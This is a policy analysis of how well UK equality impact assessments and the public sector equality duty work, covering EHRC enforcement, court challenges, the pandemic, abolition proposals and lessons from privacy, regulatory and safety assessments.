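The EHRC found that the Welsh Government had failed to carry out and publish assessments for many policies that needed them, and had published an annual equality report 11 days late. The missing assessments were more serious, because a late report about the previous year cannot deprive anyone of a service such as a school meal. But a missed deadline is easy to prove, so a regulator might be tempted to spend too much time on failures of that kind.

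The Welsh action plan runs until November 2027. *EHRC reminds departments of equality duties* (Markson, 2025) reports that the plan includes training for ministers, senior civil servants and special advisers, new guidance, and a system for checking the quality of assessments. Training ministers makes sense, since the duty falls on them personally. The quality checks could also help, provided the checkers can delay a policy. If they can only send back incomplete forms, officials will learn to complete the forms without making better decisions.

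Five years is a long time to continue informal persuasion without success. The EHRC might reply that lawyers would have used up money and goodwill, and that persuasion sometimes works. But its own account suggests that the claimants' case helped bring about the agreement, because the EHRC cited the Welsh Government's concession as one reason for offering it.

### Letters and late assessments

A few days after the Welsh agreement, the EHRC wrote to the heads of 15 UK government departments to remind them of the duty. In *Regulator reminds UK government departments of equality duties* (2025), the EHRC said it would spend the next year checking whether departments had published their equality information and objectives. It also planned to work with departments on policies that needed particular care, and hoped to avoid using its legal powers.

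The EHRC had already sent all departments a similar reminder after the Home Office assessment in 2020. The equalities minister, Kemi Badenoch, sent them another in December 2021, which the EHRC welcomed in *Our letter to the Minister for Equalities on government departments*. Reminders take little effort, so they can be worthwhile even if they achieve little. But it is a bigger problem when officials consider the duty only after announcing a policy than when they forget it.

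The EHRC worked with all 42 integrated care boards, which plan local health services in England, and concluded that every one was now meeting its duties. The boards had considered problems such as the inappropriate detention of autistic people and people with learning disabilities. Checking whether the boards consider such problems is far more useful than checking for a missing report, but the EHRC did not say how many people the boards had stopped detaining.

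NHS Fife, a Scottish health board, shows how hard it is to make up for a missing assessment. Sandie Peggie, a nurse, complained about having to share a changing room with a transgender doctor on Christmas Eve 2023. The board suspended her, and she took the case to an employment tribunal. STV News' *NHS board told to urgently comply with single-sex spaces rules* reports that the EHRC wrote to the board on 21 February 2025. The board admitted that it had never assessed how its changing-room policy would affect different groups, and promised to publish an assessment by 30 September.

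That assessment came too late to inform what managers did in 2023, but it could still improve the arrangements for everyone who uses the changing rooms now. The board had already audited its changing rooms, toilets and lockers, so it should at least know the alternatives. However, it was writing the assessment while defending itself in the tribunal, so officials had the same reason as in the late court cases not to find fault with the original policy.

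The EHRC made enforcing the duty a priority in its 2025 to 2028 plan, but neither its 2026 review of Welsh councils nor Engender's joint statement that November suggests much improvement yet. Northern Ireland's regulator has not prevented long-running failures either. Irish Legal News' *Investigation finds CCEA failed to comply with its equality scheme* describes an exams body that had not properly followed its own scheme for several years.

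### Courts and the regulator compared

Courts have generally dealt with particular decisions faster than the EHRC has. Users of the Independent Living Fund won in court 11 months after the minister decided to close it, and the High Court ruled on the XL Bully assessments 10 months after owning the dogs became a crime. The EHRC finished its Home Office assessment within months of publishing the terms of reference, but the department took over four more years to complete the resulting work. The EHRC could be faster than any court if it intervened while officials were still choosing between options, but in the Home Office and Fife cases it intervened after the harm or the dispute.

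A claimant usually challenges one decision, although other public bodies may learn from the judgment, as Welsh councils did after Caerphilly. The EHRC can deal with a whole department or all 42 care boards at once, and can look into problems that no individual has the evidence to take to court. But it has to choose its targets, and a person whose day centre is closing next month cannot force it to take up her case.

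The claimant's legal costs were at least £25,000 in about half of the cases for which Bondy and colleagues had figures, and over £50,000 in a fifth. Public legal aid paid for 71% of the cases. The courts also ordered 64 of the 103 losing claimants to pay costs. An EHRC investigation costs the affected person nothing, but the public still pays for the regulator's staff and for the officials who answer its questions.

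The evidence of better decisions is stronger for court rulings than for the EHRC's agreements, at least for individuals. After a court struck down a decision, the claimant usually got a better one, though equality cases may be less successful than others. The EHRC's agreements have mostly changed training, guidance and management. These changes could improve thousands of later decisions, which would matter more than 30 successful claimants, but nobody has shown that they do.

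The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EHRC, because a claimant knows whether she kept her care package, while a person who benefits from a better policy may never know that officials considered a worse one. The EHRC could make its work easier to judge by publishing findings about decisions as well as procedures. In Wales, it could pick 20 policies before the action plan ends in November 2027 and report when officials assessed each one, which options were still open then and whether ministers changed anything. The public would learn more from this than from the number of officials who had attended the training.

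## What happened when the government stopped asking for assessments?

Since 2011 no English regulation has required public bodies to write equality assessments, and in 2012 the prime minister told officials they could usually do without them. Departments and councils kept writing them, but nobody seems to have measured whether they wrote fewer or whether their decisions got better or worse.

### What ministers dropped

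Later in 2011, after the merged equality duty took effect, ministers made the first English regulations to support it. These left out any requirement to assess policies, as did the 2017 regulations that replaced them. The old rules had also been fairly loose. Cairns notes that the sex equality duty obliged public bodies to assess the impact of their policies, but did not legally require an EIA as such.

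On 19 November 2012 David Cameron, the Conservative prime minister, told business leaders that the government was "calling time" on EIAs. In *Prime Minister's speech to CBI*, he presented this, along with fewer consultations and higher charges for judicial review, as a way to speed up government. He thought the Equality Act was "not a bad piece of legislation", but complained that officials had gone far beyond it by assessing every decision. He said Whitehall had "smart people" who considered equality while they made policy, so it did not need "all this extra tick-box stuff".

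Officials could skip an assessment only "if these issues have been properly considered". Section 149 stayed in force because only Parliament could repeal it, and Wales and Scotland kept their own requirements. Cameron had therefore withdrawn his government's demand for a document that no law required. *If you will the end, do you will the means?*, in Local Government Lawyer, says it is fair to call this "a merely symbolic gesture" but predicts that it will still influence standards.

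BBC News' *Cameron 'calls time' on Labour's equality impact assessments* quotes Yvette Cooper, Labour's equalities spokesperson, as saying Cameron wanted to "destroy the evidence that his decisions are widening the gap". She had a point about evidence, because outsiders can use a published assessment even if ministers ignore it. NIESR's *Government ‘analysis’ on equality impacts flawed* criticised the government's assessments of its welfare reforms, but called them the most detailed evidence on the reforms' effects since 2010.

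Cameron's condition is also hard to apply. Ruth, the imaginary official with the repairs app, sincerely believes she has considered equality properly, so under Cameron's rule she could skip the form and save an afternoon. Nothing would be lost if she was only going to write "neutral" in every row. But an official who would have noticed a problem while filling in the disability row might now miss it.

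### Why officials kept writing them

In January 2021, a minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that departments "routinely undertake" equality assessments (Badenoch, *Equality*, 2021). They still do. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) summarises the expected effects on equality of every policy in a large NHS bill. The department published it in May 2026, with a separate assessment of the plan to abolish NHS England, and updated both in September. The Office for Equality and Opportunity's *Draft equality impact assessment* (2026), which covers a bill on conversion practices, has a heading for each of eight protected characteristics, much like the rows in Ruth's template.

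Councils have also kept doing assessments. Derby City Council's *Equality impact assessments* has a standard form for staff and lists completed assessments going back to 2013. The subjects include council tax support and RADAR keys, which disabled people use to open locked toilets.

The duty survived, so officials still need evidence that they complied with it. Even Andrew Dinsmore, who wants Parliament to abolish the duty, makes this point in his paper for the Fairness and Meritocracy Commission.

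Ruth's figures show how strong this incentive is. A polished record costs her council £400 and cuts its chance of losing a case from 40% to 10%. With £200,000 at stake, that reduction saves an expected £60,000 if somebody sues, so the record pays for itself once the chance of a challenge passes about 0.7%. Ruth's council faces a 1% chance, so she would be wise to write the record even after the prime minister has told her she doesn't have to.

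By the same calculation, a form about new office printers is a waste of time because nobody will sue over them, whereas people may well sue over a decision about a day centre. Cameron's announcement should therefore have reduced the paperwork for minor decisions and had little effect on controversial ones. That would have been sensible, but nobody has the figures to show whether it happened.

Even when a government writes an impact assessment, it may come too late to affect the decision. *Marking Their Own Homework, After the Deadline* (Lyu, 2026) describes the government's plan to change how migrants earn permanent residence in Britain. By July 2026 about 200,000 people had responded to the consultation, and ministers had confirmed that the changes would apply retrospectively. They had not published the impact assessments, which they promised "in due course". Lyu does not suggest that the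 government has broken the law, and officials may have shown ministers a draft. But outsiders cannot tell whether the assessments could still change the plan.

### The missing figures

MPs have asked departments how many assessments they write, without much success. The Department for Education said it kept no record. An MP asked the Department for Transport to list every policy it had assessed since 2010, with the results. The department said compiling the list would cost too much.

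The campaign group Compassion in Politics analysed 175 assessments that the government published between 2010 and 2021. According to Equally Ours' *Compassion in Politics report*, one in three policies was likely to harm at least one protected group, and 25% were likely to harm disabled people. So officials do sometimes record that a policy is likely to cause harm. But the sample contains fewer than 15 assessments a year for the whole government, so if departments wrote them routinely, most are missing from the analysis. The percentages also don't show whether ministers changed any of these policies after reading about the harm.

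The UK government's *Letter to ministers on Public Sector Equality Duty assessments* says that the law does not require departments to publish assessments, and that expecting them to do so could have a "chilling effect" on the advice ministers receive. An official may be more willing to tell a minister that a policy will hurt disabled people if the advice stays private, but the minister can also ignore private advice more easily. Because departments can keep assessments private, a fall in published assessments after 2012 would not prove that officials were writing fewer.

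The Women's Budget Group has observed a pattern of poor assessments by departments, and some cases in which departments wrote none. This is evidence of poor practice, but not of a decline since 2012, because it includes no comparison with earlier years.

In March 2026 Labour ministers made much the same complaint as Cameron. In *Ministers rip up consultation culture*, the Cabinet Office promised to make equality assessments "proportionate" and ensure that they "actually improve policy and outcomes". An MP asked how many assessments since July 2024 would not have been done under the new policy, and what they had cost. Nick Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Equality*, replied for the Cabinet Office that it kept no central record and could not estimate the number or the staff time. Another MP asked the government to publish its revised guidance, and Malhotra (2026), in *Equality*, pointed to the existing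 guidance.

Ministers may be right that officials waste time on trivial assessments, but they cannot show how much, and will not be able to tell whether the new policy has saved any. Dzimwasha and Hodgkin, researchers at the Institute for Government think tank, welcomed the plan in *Clearing the consultation sludge is welcome*, but argued that the government should judge success by whether it delivers policies faster and better, not by how many hours it saves. They also pointed out that an equality assessment had not prevented the Windrush scandal.

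Comparing England with Wales and Scotland, which kept compulsory assessments, gives only a rough idea of what England lost. English public bodies mostly went on writing assessments, so the comparison is between assessments required by law and assessments done out of habit. Welsh bodies must publish more of their work, so bad assessments are easier to find in Wales. The three nations have also had different governing parties and budgets, and no auditor seems to have examined English councils in the way the Auditor General examined 44 Welsh bodies. The Welsh and Scottish reviews do show that a legal requirement did not make officials start early or research well, but they cannot show that English officials did no worse without one.

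### Four governments in the pandemic

The decisions to close schools and impose a lockdown in March 2020 allow a slightly better comparison, because all four governments in the UK made them at about the same time. Assessments were compulsory everywhere except in England, where the UK government made these decisions.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) found that none of the four governments carried out a detailed impact assessment before closing schools. The UK government had written an equality analysis of its emergency legislation, but it was general and did not detail how school closures would affect different groups. John Swinney, Scotland's deputy first minister, told the inquiry that his government had not had time to assess the closures. Michelle O'Neill, Northern Ireland's deputy first minister, said that her government had effectively suspended its normal assessments, and accepted that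 it had not considered unequal effects as a result.

Some of them had more time than this suggests. In February 2020 officials in Northern Ireland noted that they should consider writing a document on the cumulative effects of the pandemic, but nobody acted on the note. Karen Pearson, a senior official there, thought her office "should have found a way to make time". Even one page, written in an afternoon, could have reminded ministers that some children had no computer and that others relied on school for their main meal.

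The Welsh Government wrote no impact assessments until two months after the lockdown began, which the inquiry called too late. The UK government's *Equality analysis of social distancing measures* (2020) is dated 12 May, seven weeks after the lockdown began. So the UK government may have written its analysis first, even though only the Welsh Government was legally required to assess. But Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told the inquiry that he neither received nor considered any equality impact assessments when he imposed or eased restrictions. If he was right, the officials' May analysis did not inform his decisions.

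Later assessments had more effect. The inquiry credits them with the Welsh decision to allow indoor visits to care home and hospice residents from 28 August 2020, when the rules still banned most indoor gatherings. The summary assessment is dated the day before the change, so it probably recorded work officials had already done.

The inquiry also thought the UK government might have treated children better if it had formally assessed their rights. In the summer and autumn of 2020, Wales exempted children under 11 from social distancing and Scotland exempted those under 12 from the "rule of six", which limited gatherings to six people. England made no such exception. One official explained that ministers wanted the rules to be clear and simple.

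Lack of information was only one obstacle in England. On 11 October Helen Whately, the social care minister, told the health secretary, Matt Hancock, that there was no "robust rationale" for including children and that an exemption would make a great difference to families. He replied that Downing Street did not "want to go there". A written assessment might have forced somebody in Downing Street to give a reason, but Whately had already made the argument without an assessment.

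Cameron had trusted smart people to consider equality as they worked. Michael Gove, a senior minister during the pandemic, told the inquiry that "we all had the concerns of children in our mind", but accepted that the government had not paid enough attention to them. His evidence suggests that good intentions were not enough. However, the Welsh Government, which had a legal duty to consider children's rights, also closed schools without assessing the effect on children. Both examples come from an emergency, so neither shows what happens when officials have months to plan a routine change.

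### Should Parliament abolish the duty?

The 2013 review recommended keeping the duty and reviewing it again in 2016. The Fairness and Meritocracy Commission points out that the second review has never taken place, and does not know why. A second review might have shown what had happened since Cameron's speech, though it would have needed a better panel than the first to persuade everyone. McColgan, a barrister and law professor, complained that most members of the supposedly independent 2013 group could reasonably be seen as having an interest in gutting the duty.

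The Conservatives previously wanted to drop only the form, but in June 2026 a Conservative politician said the party, now in opposition, would abolish the duty itself (*When equality law serves terrorists and murderers*, Daily Telegraph). Dinsmore's legal advice to the party leader, Kemi Badenoch, sets out the argument in more detail.

Dinsmore thinks the duty is too vague and that its aims can conflict, because favouring one group to improve its opportunities may make another resentful and damage relations between them. He also objects that the duty covers any private body that carries out a public function, so judges have to decide who must comply. If Parliament keeps the duty, he would limit it to a list of named bodies, which ministers could extend. That would make the law clearer, but a company running a prison could escape the duty until a minister added it.

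His most important argument is that other laws already protect people, because anyone who suffers discrimination can still sue and a court can strike down a decision if a public body ignored something relevant. But *Bridges*, the facial recognition case, shows a gap in that protection. Bridges's lawyers did not allege that the police software was biased, so Bridges could hardly have won a discrimination claim. And a court will normally strike down a decision because officials ignored something only if the law required them to consider it, or if it was so obviously relevant that ignoring it was irrational. Without the equality duty, the police might have had no obligation to find out whether the software was biased.

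Dinsmore's argument that ordinary judicial review protects people just as well is also in tension with the argument that abolition would greatly reduce the number of lawsuits. If judicial review does protect people as well, most of the lawsuits would continue after abolition, especially as claimants often combine the equality duty with other grounds. A large fall in lawsuits would mean that the duty had been protecting people in ways that other laws do not. Abolition could still save officials a good deal of paperwork. The Spectator published an article arguing that managers produce excessive paperwork because they fear for their careers if they cannot prove they ticked every equality box. That fits Ruth's incentives, but nobody knows how many hours the paperwork takes.

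Bridget Phillipson, the minister for women and equalities, defended the duty in June 2026, saying that it "makes our services fairer for everyone". She would find it hard to prove this from the Welsh audits or the Scottish inquiry. Equality organisations have been much more critical of how the duty works in practice. In a joint statement published by Engender in November 2026, Scottish groups said that public bodies treat equality as an "add on" and that the duty was "categorically not delivering" its purpose. They did not address the Conservative plan directly, but they want the opposite, with more prescriptive rules, stronger enforcement and consequences for public bodies that do nothing.

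The Conservatives and the Scottish groups agree that public bodies often produce paperwork without much benefit, but they disagree about whether the duty can be improved. The Scottish groups have to explain why more detailed rules would work when the detailed Welsh ones have not worked well. They answer that leaders face no penalty for failure. Dinsmore has to explain why officials would ask who might be harmed if no law required it. The pandemic gives some reason to doubt that they would, and equal reason to doubt that a legal requirement makes them ask in time.

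### A new duty for England

The Conservatives plan to abolish one equality duty, while the government is preparing to add another, the socio-economic duty in section 1 of the Equality Act. It requires certain public bodies, when they make strategic decisions, to have due regard to reducing the unequal outcomes that result from socio-economic disadvantage. This would cover poverty, which is not a protected characteristic. The duty has applied in Scotland since April 2018 and in Wales since March 2021, but ministers have never brought it into force in England.

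Labour promised to do so in its 2024 manifesto, and the Covid-19 inquiry recommended it the following year. On 25 March 2026 the UK government (2026) agreed and said it was drafting guidance. In the same document it refused to make assessments of children's rights compulsory, because they might become "a mechanical recitation of points". The next day it announced that it would cut back on unnecessary equality assessments.

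These positions are consistent if public bodies can fulfil a duty without filling in a form. But English officials kept writing equality assessments when no regulation required them, and they will probably do the same for the new duty. Just Fair's *The socio-economic duty* reports that 10% of English councils have already chosen to adopt the duty formally, and another 51% consider themselves "working in the spirit" of it, usually by adding socio-economic disadvantage to their equality assessments.

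Supporters can point to Merseyside's fire service, which adopted the duty voluntarily in 2021. Firth (2026) explains in *Labour has a chance to make the socio-economic duty mean something* that the service had required applicants to hold a driving licence, then realised that poorer people were less likely to have one. It dropped the requirement and offered successful applicants from 20 deprived areas help with paying for a licence. In 2022 this brought in 195 extra applications, 48% of them from the most deprived tenth of areas.

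This inquiry changed a decision, but like the Welsh bus interchange it was an easy case, because the service wanted more applicants from those areas. More applications may not mean more firefighters from poor families. In OpenVoiceNews' *Kemi Badenoch Criticises Labour’s Equality Reform as “Ineffective Bureaucracy”* (2025), Badenoch warned that councils would spend money on lengthy assessments while roads deteriorated. She added that the EHRC could not identify clear benefits from the duty in Scotland and Wales.

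In September 2026 the government announced a Class Unit, whose early priorities include bringing the duty into force. A month later Firth was still calling for a clear timetable. Ministers could use the delay to collect the evidence that nobody collected in 2011. They could record which budget options 30 English councils consider now, who would lose out under each and which one councillors choose, then do the same two years after the duty starts.

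## What keeps an assessment from becoming box-ticking?

Before the socio-economic duty starts in England, ministers will have to decide what sort of assessment they want from councils. The failures of equality assessments suggest seven conditions for a useful one. Officials start the assessment early, and somebody who is not responsible for the policy writes or checks it. The decision-maker responds to it in writing, the people affected contribute evidence, and the public sees it before the decision. Somebody can send the decision back, and somebody later checks what happened. Few equality assessments have met all seven conditions, and much of the evidence for them therefore comes from assessments of privacy, regulation, aircraft safety and the environment.

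### An early start

The Welsh auditors kept finding assessments that started too late to change the policy. An American case shows how this happens.

Since April 2003, US federal departments have had to write a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy a computer system that holds personal information. Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, compared how two departments assessed the same technology, a radio chip that a machine can read without touching it. The Department of State wanted every passport to carry a chip holding the owner's photograph and details.

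By January 2003 the department's officials were already discussing the main danger. A stranger with a radio reader might collect the details from a passport in somebody's pocket, or learn just enough to pick out Americans in a crowd and attack them. But the department did not order tests until February 2005, several months after it finished the privacy assessment and in the same month that it published the proposed rule. The public version of the assessment was seven paragraphs long and did not mention the radio chip or any risk to privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan thought it quite possible that no fuller version existed. The department never properly considered whether a passport needed a radio chip.

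British regulators have had similar trouble. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) independently checks the evidence behind government departments' proposed regulations. In *Independent scrutiny and the Better Regulation Framework* (2021), the RPC complained that it could often comment only after officials had considered and discarded the alternatives to regulation. It also couldn't fail an assessment for this until the government changed the system in 2023.

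Officials can also start too early. *Public Sector Equality Duty*, the independent analysis of the Scottish Government's consultation on its equality rules, found that most respondents wanted earlier assessments. But a couple of public authorities warned that they might then assess only the principle of a policy. They have a point, because if a council has said only that it wants to "modernise day care", nobody can count the people who would lose a place. The council could write a page about the options at the start and a fuller assessment once it has a plan. That means more work, but the first page is probably more valuable than the fuller assessment.

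### An author or checker who does not own the policy

Ruth, the imaginary official with the repairs app, had to look for faults in her own project. Someone outside the project would have less to lose by finding one.

The other department in Bamberger and Mulligan's comparison was Homeland Security, which wanted to put radio chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry, to record when they left the country by land. Its two privacy assessments, of 8 and 33 pages, explained how the data would move, what could go wrong and what the department would do about it. The chip would hold only a number, which would mean nothing to anyone without access to the department's database. Homeland Security may not have had to write these assessments, because White House guidance let departments choose whether to assess systems that held information about foreigners.

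Both departments worked under the same law, with little supervision from Congress or the White House. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference to Nuala O'Connor Kelly, Homeland Security's chief privacy officer. Congress had created her post by law, and she reported directly to the head of the department. She prevented the department and the White House from editing the privacy assessments. She also hired privacy specialists, placed some of them in the units that ran the programmes, and helped set up a committee of outside experts. At State, the official responsible for privacy also ran the department's administration, and after May 2005 the post was empty for over a year.

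This is useful evidence because the technology and the legal requirement were the same. But it covers only two programmes, and Kelly had other advantages, including a supportive boss and a new department with few settled habits. Her influence also had limits. In the official figures for 2006, Homeland Security lacked a compliant assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one. State reported assessments for 151% of its systems, an impossible figure that came from a difference in terminology. These figures made State look far better at protecting privacy than Homeland Security.

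A checker can also be formally independent and still be useless. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough to use. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, had written the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and another company, QinetiQ, was supposed to provide independent advice.

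*The Nimrod Review* (2009), barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation for the government, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over thirty years, so the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. QinetiQ had supported signing off the work without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the deaths.

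Nobody has made such a strong claim about outcomes for an equality assessment. An investigator can trace a fire to a fuel leak and a hot pipe, then check what was written about them in the safety case. People could have seen before the crash that most of the hazards were unresolved, although the crucial one is easier to spot in hindsight.

Independence can make an assessment less relevant. An outsider will know less about boiler repairs than Ruth does, and her team may tell the outsider less than they would tell a colleague. Kelly's solution was to put specialists inside the operating units, where they could hear about a plan while it was still changing. But specialists who share an office and a deadline with the project team may start to want what the team wants, so they probably need a boss elsewhere who will back them when they object.

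### A written answer from the decision-maker

Equality officers in Wales could not recall a decision-maker challenging an assessment. Leaders would find it harder to ignore a serious problem in an assessment if they had to reply to it in writing. In the day centre example, the council leader might have to write: "We know that 75 people will have nowhere to go. We are closing the centre because we would rather spend the £300,000 on care at home." Voters could disagree with that choice, and a later council could check whether the money went on care at home.

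There is little evidence that a duty to reply works. White House privacy guidance already told departments to say what choices they had made because of an assessment. But the State Department's passport assessment left out most of what the guidance required, and the department went ahead anyway. A duty to reply is not much use unless somebody notices when the reply is missing.

The closest British evidence concerns overdue reviews of existing regulations. Stephen Gibson, who chairs the RPC, writes to departments' most senior officials and publishes what they promise. *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (Gibson, 2026) reports mixed results. The Department for Transport missed its first deadline, of June 2025. After Gibson wrote in December, its top official promised to finish by March 2027, and the department has since completed seven of the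 nine reviews that were overdue in May 2026. The housing ministry promised to clear its backlog by November 2026 but still had six overdue reviews that month, the same number as in May. The head of the Food Standards Agency promised to write again in the autumn, and its backlog is also unchanged.

So a written commitment may help get a document finished, at least in some departments. Answering a finding about harm is harder, because the minister may have to admit something embarrassing. In the Scottish consultation, the Coalition for Racial Equality and Rights proposed that each public body state whether it was continuing a policy unchanged because it had found no impact, continuing it with changes, pausing it to look for changes, or abandoning it. This would make it easier to count how often assessments changed anything. But officials could tick one of four boxes as thoughtlessly as they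 now write "neutral", so they should also have to give a reason.

### Evidence from the people affected

People outside a department can notice problems that its officials have not thought of. The visitors with low vision who improved the Welsh bus interchange found faults that its designers had missed, and outsiders also raised problems with the American visitor forms. Kelly met privacy and immigration organisations, which were worried that a visitor might have no way to correct a mistaken record, and that the rules on how long the department would keep the data were unclear. An official whose job is to record departures has little reason to think about how a visitor who has gone home would correct a record. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, the later assessments and the design of the programme reflected points from these meetings and from experts' comments.

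In both examples, officials could respond without giving up the project, which is harder for a council that has to save money.

Taking part also takes people's time. Inclusion Scotland, a disabled people's organisation, told the Scottish consultation that public bodies asked for help without taking account of the "expense, time and energy" involved. Other respondents warned of "consultation fatigue", and some pointed out that people might have to relive traumatic experiences. If thirty councils each ask the same small charity about their new websites, its staff could spend much of the year answering them. Councils could ask once and share the answers, use existing research where it is good enough, and pay people for their help. They could then save interviews for questions that only those people can answer.

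### Publication before the decision

Outsiders can correct an assessment if officials publish it while they are still deciding. Critics of the American chip passport achieved a lot with very little information. The State Department released its seven-paragraph assessment only after publishing the proposed rule, which rejected encryption on the ground that the chip held only what was already printed in the passport. Critics pointed out that a stranger could read the chip through somebody's coat, but not the printed page. The final rule added shielding in the cover, a code to lock out unauthorised readers, and encryption. The changes came with a year's delay.

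These were real improvements, but State's privacy assessment deserves almost no credit for them, and the department kept the radio chip. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that when the public can comment only on a well-developed plan, officials are more likely to make small changes to it than to choose a different technology. If the critics had known in 2003 that officials were worried about strangers with chip readers, they might have persuaded the department to use a chip that a reader has to touch, and perhaps saved it a year.

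Publication may also make authors guarded. Ruth would probably not write "nobody on the team has thought about deaf tenants" in a document that the local newspaper will read. An American court accepted a version of this argument in 2006, when it refused a privacy group's request for draft assessments of a system for screening airline passengers. The drafts came before the decision, and freedom of information law exempts such documents. The UK government has a similar worry about a "chilling effect" on advice to ministers.

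The public doesn't need to see everything, though. A council could publish the options, the evidence and the number of people each option would harm, but keep private its officials' advice on which one to choose. Some officials would still understate an embarrassing number, but an independent checker with access to the original data could catch some of these cases.

### Someone who can send the decision back

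The Regulatory Policy Committee cannot stop a policy, but it can tell a department that its assessment is not good enough. The committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments since 2023. Only 70% were fit for purpose when departments first submitted them. After the committee explained the problems and departments revised their work, 95% were fit for purpose, and the remaining six were rated "red", meaning they were not. About 30 assessments went from failing to passing. Half of the Home Office's first submissions failed, as did one in seven from the Department for Transport, which had the best record.

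This is good evidence that an outside checker can improve a document. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Why the RPC matters because independent scrutiny improves UK regulation* (2026) also credits the committee with improving regulation itself. That may be true, but the committee was making the case for its own work, and the ratings don't show whether regulation improved, because a department can sometimes pass by better explaining why it rejected an option months ago.

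The committee also has little influence if a department does not wait for it. The Immigration and Asylum Bill would change asylum appeals, claims based on family life, and large organisations' reports on modern slavery. The Home Office introduced it in the House of Commons on 30 June 2026 (UK Parliament, *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, 2026). The committee received the impact assessment that day, and the department published it the same day (Regulatory Policy Committee, *RPC statement*, 2026), so the committee had no chance to ask for changes first.

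Six weeks later the committee rated the assessment red. EIN's *RPC gives 'red', 'not fit for purpose' rating for two measures* reports that the Home Office had not shown how it identified credible options or why it preferred the ones it chose, and had quantified few of the effects. The committee's opinion covered only the two measures that directly affect businesses, so it left out most of the bill's effects on asylum seekers. The separate equality assessment was the best hope for a proper analysis of those effects, but the *Immigration and Asylum Bill EIA* considers the bill "as introduced in Parliament", by which time the Home Office had already made its main choices.

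The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion* (2026) states that the rating is advisory and does not judge the policy. The bill went on to the House of Lords on 18 November, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). Similarly, the Employment Rights Bill became law in 2025 although the committee had found eight of its 23 assessments unfit, according to Personnel Today's *RPC warns of lower pay and fewer jobs under Employment Rights Bill*. Members of Parliament can still use a red rating in debate, but a minister with a majority can tolerate the embarrassment. Ministers may also be right about a policy that their officials have analysed badly.

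Environmental assessment in the United States shows what can happen when the checker has more power. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam. Many agencies resisted at first. In 1973 the law professor Joseph Sax predicted that such laws would produce little except material for law reviews and contracts for environmental consultants.

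Then judges began ordering agencies to follow the procedure, and issued injunctions that delayed projects at great expense. A White House council published three increasingly detailed sets of guidelines. Bamberger and Mulligan report that many people inside and outside the agencies came to believe the law had made environmental concerns a normal part of government. They also report that agency staff themselves credited the outside pressure for this change.

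Serge Taylor's 1984 book *Making Bureaucracies Think*, which examined the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, is probably the best study of how these statements affected projects. Bamberger and Mulligan draw on it for the conclusion that an agency's environmental unit was effective if it was committed, autonomous and clear about its goals, and had outside support. Kelly had all four at Homeland Security.

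This evidence covers how agencies behaved, but not what share of dams and roads they redesigned. Congress also passed several other environmental laws in the 1970s, and public opinion was changing, so the courts were not the only cause. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies over these statements. If agencies now start to neglect the statements, that will be some evidence that the judges mattered.

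Privacy assessments never had comparable enforcement. By 2008 nobody had challenged one in court, and President Bush had not kept the senior White House post that supervised privacy policy. *Comments to OMB* (2024), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, lists the FBI, the Postal Service and Homeland Security among the agencies that had failed to complete required assessments over the previous decade. Congress's audit office, the GAO, made 62 recommendations to agencies about their privacy programmes. Kelly's success at Homeland Security evidently did not last, or spread to other agencies by itself.

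### A check afterwards

Almost nobody in the Welsh audit checked whether an assessment's forecasts had come true. Even when the law requires a review, government departments often miss the deadline. UK departments must review many regulations within five years, but in 2021 they completed only 40% of these reviews on time, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025).

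The Regulatory Policy Committee began publishing the backlog of post-implementation reviews by department in April 2025, when more than 80 were overdue. Its *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) reports that the number fell to 47 by December and was still 47 the following May. By November 2026 it was 40. The timing suggests that publicity helped, although departments may have finished the easiest reviews first. The energy department now has none overdue, so it is possible to clear the backlog.

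Departments seem to be better at planning reviews of regulations than at carrying them out. The RPC judged 84% of their plans for monitoring new regulations to be good or satisfactory. Those plans mostly cover different regulations from the ones with overdue reviews, so departments may still carry them out. But the committee's rating system gives departments little reason to worry about monitoring, because a weak monitoring plan cannot earn an assessment a red rating.

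Even a review held on schedule may come too late, because someone who has lost a place at a day centre needs the council to notice within weeks, not five years. Homeland Security learned more quickly by testing the chips in its visitor forms at five border crossings before using them everywhere. Auditors reported in January 2007 that the chips could not confirm that the person leaving was the person who had entered, and the department abandoned them the next month. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the privacy assessments helped by encouraging people to examine the whole programme closely. But the department dropped the chips because they didn't work, and might have done so without the assessments.

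### The cost of meeting all seven

A council that tried to meet every condition for every decision would need too many staff. Suppose it takes 300 decisions a year and the full process takes 12 working days of staff time. That adds up to 3,600 days, or about sixteen full-time employees. If the council used the full process only for the 15 decisions most likely to hurt somebody and spent half an hour on each of the others, it would need about 200 days, or one employee. Somebody other than the policy's owner should choose the 15, because otherwise Ruth's app might be left out.

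Some decisions are too urgent to wait for an impact assessment. In April 2025 Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill in a single day so that the government could keep the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running, and few people would have let them go cold while officials compared options. The business department published the impact assessment on 22 January 2026, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025, later updated). That was nine months too late to inform the vote, and officials might have done better to spend the time finding out what the new law had done.

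Emergencies are a poor excuse for routine lateness, however. Gibson (2025) noted that bills were still reaching Parliament without an RPC opinion that should have been available, two years after the committee began publishing a statement each time this happened. A few Scottish public bodies complained that they already had to write separate assessments for equality, poverty and island communities, with more on the way. Combining these would save time and avoid repeated questions, provided the combined form did not reduce each subject to a single line.

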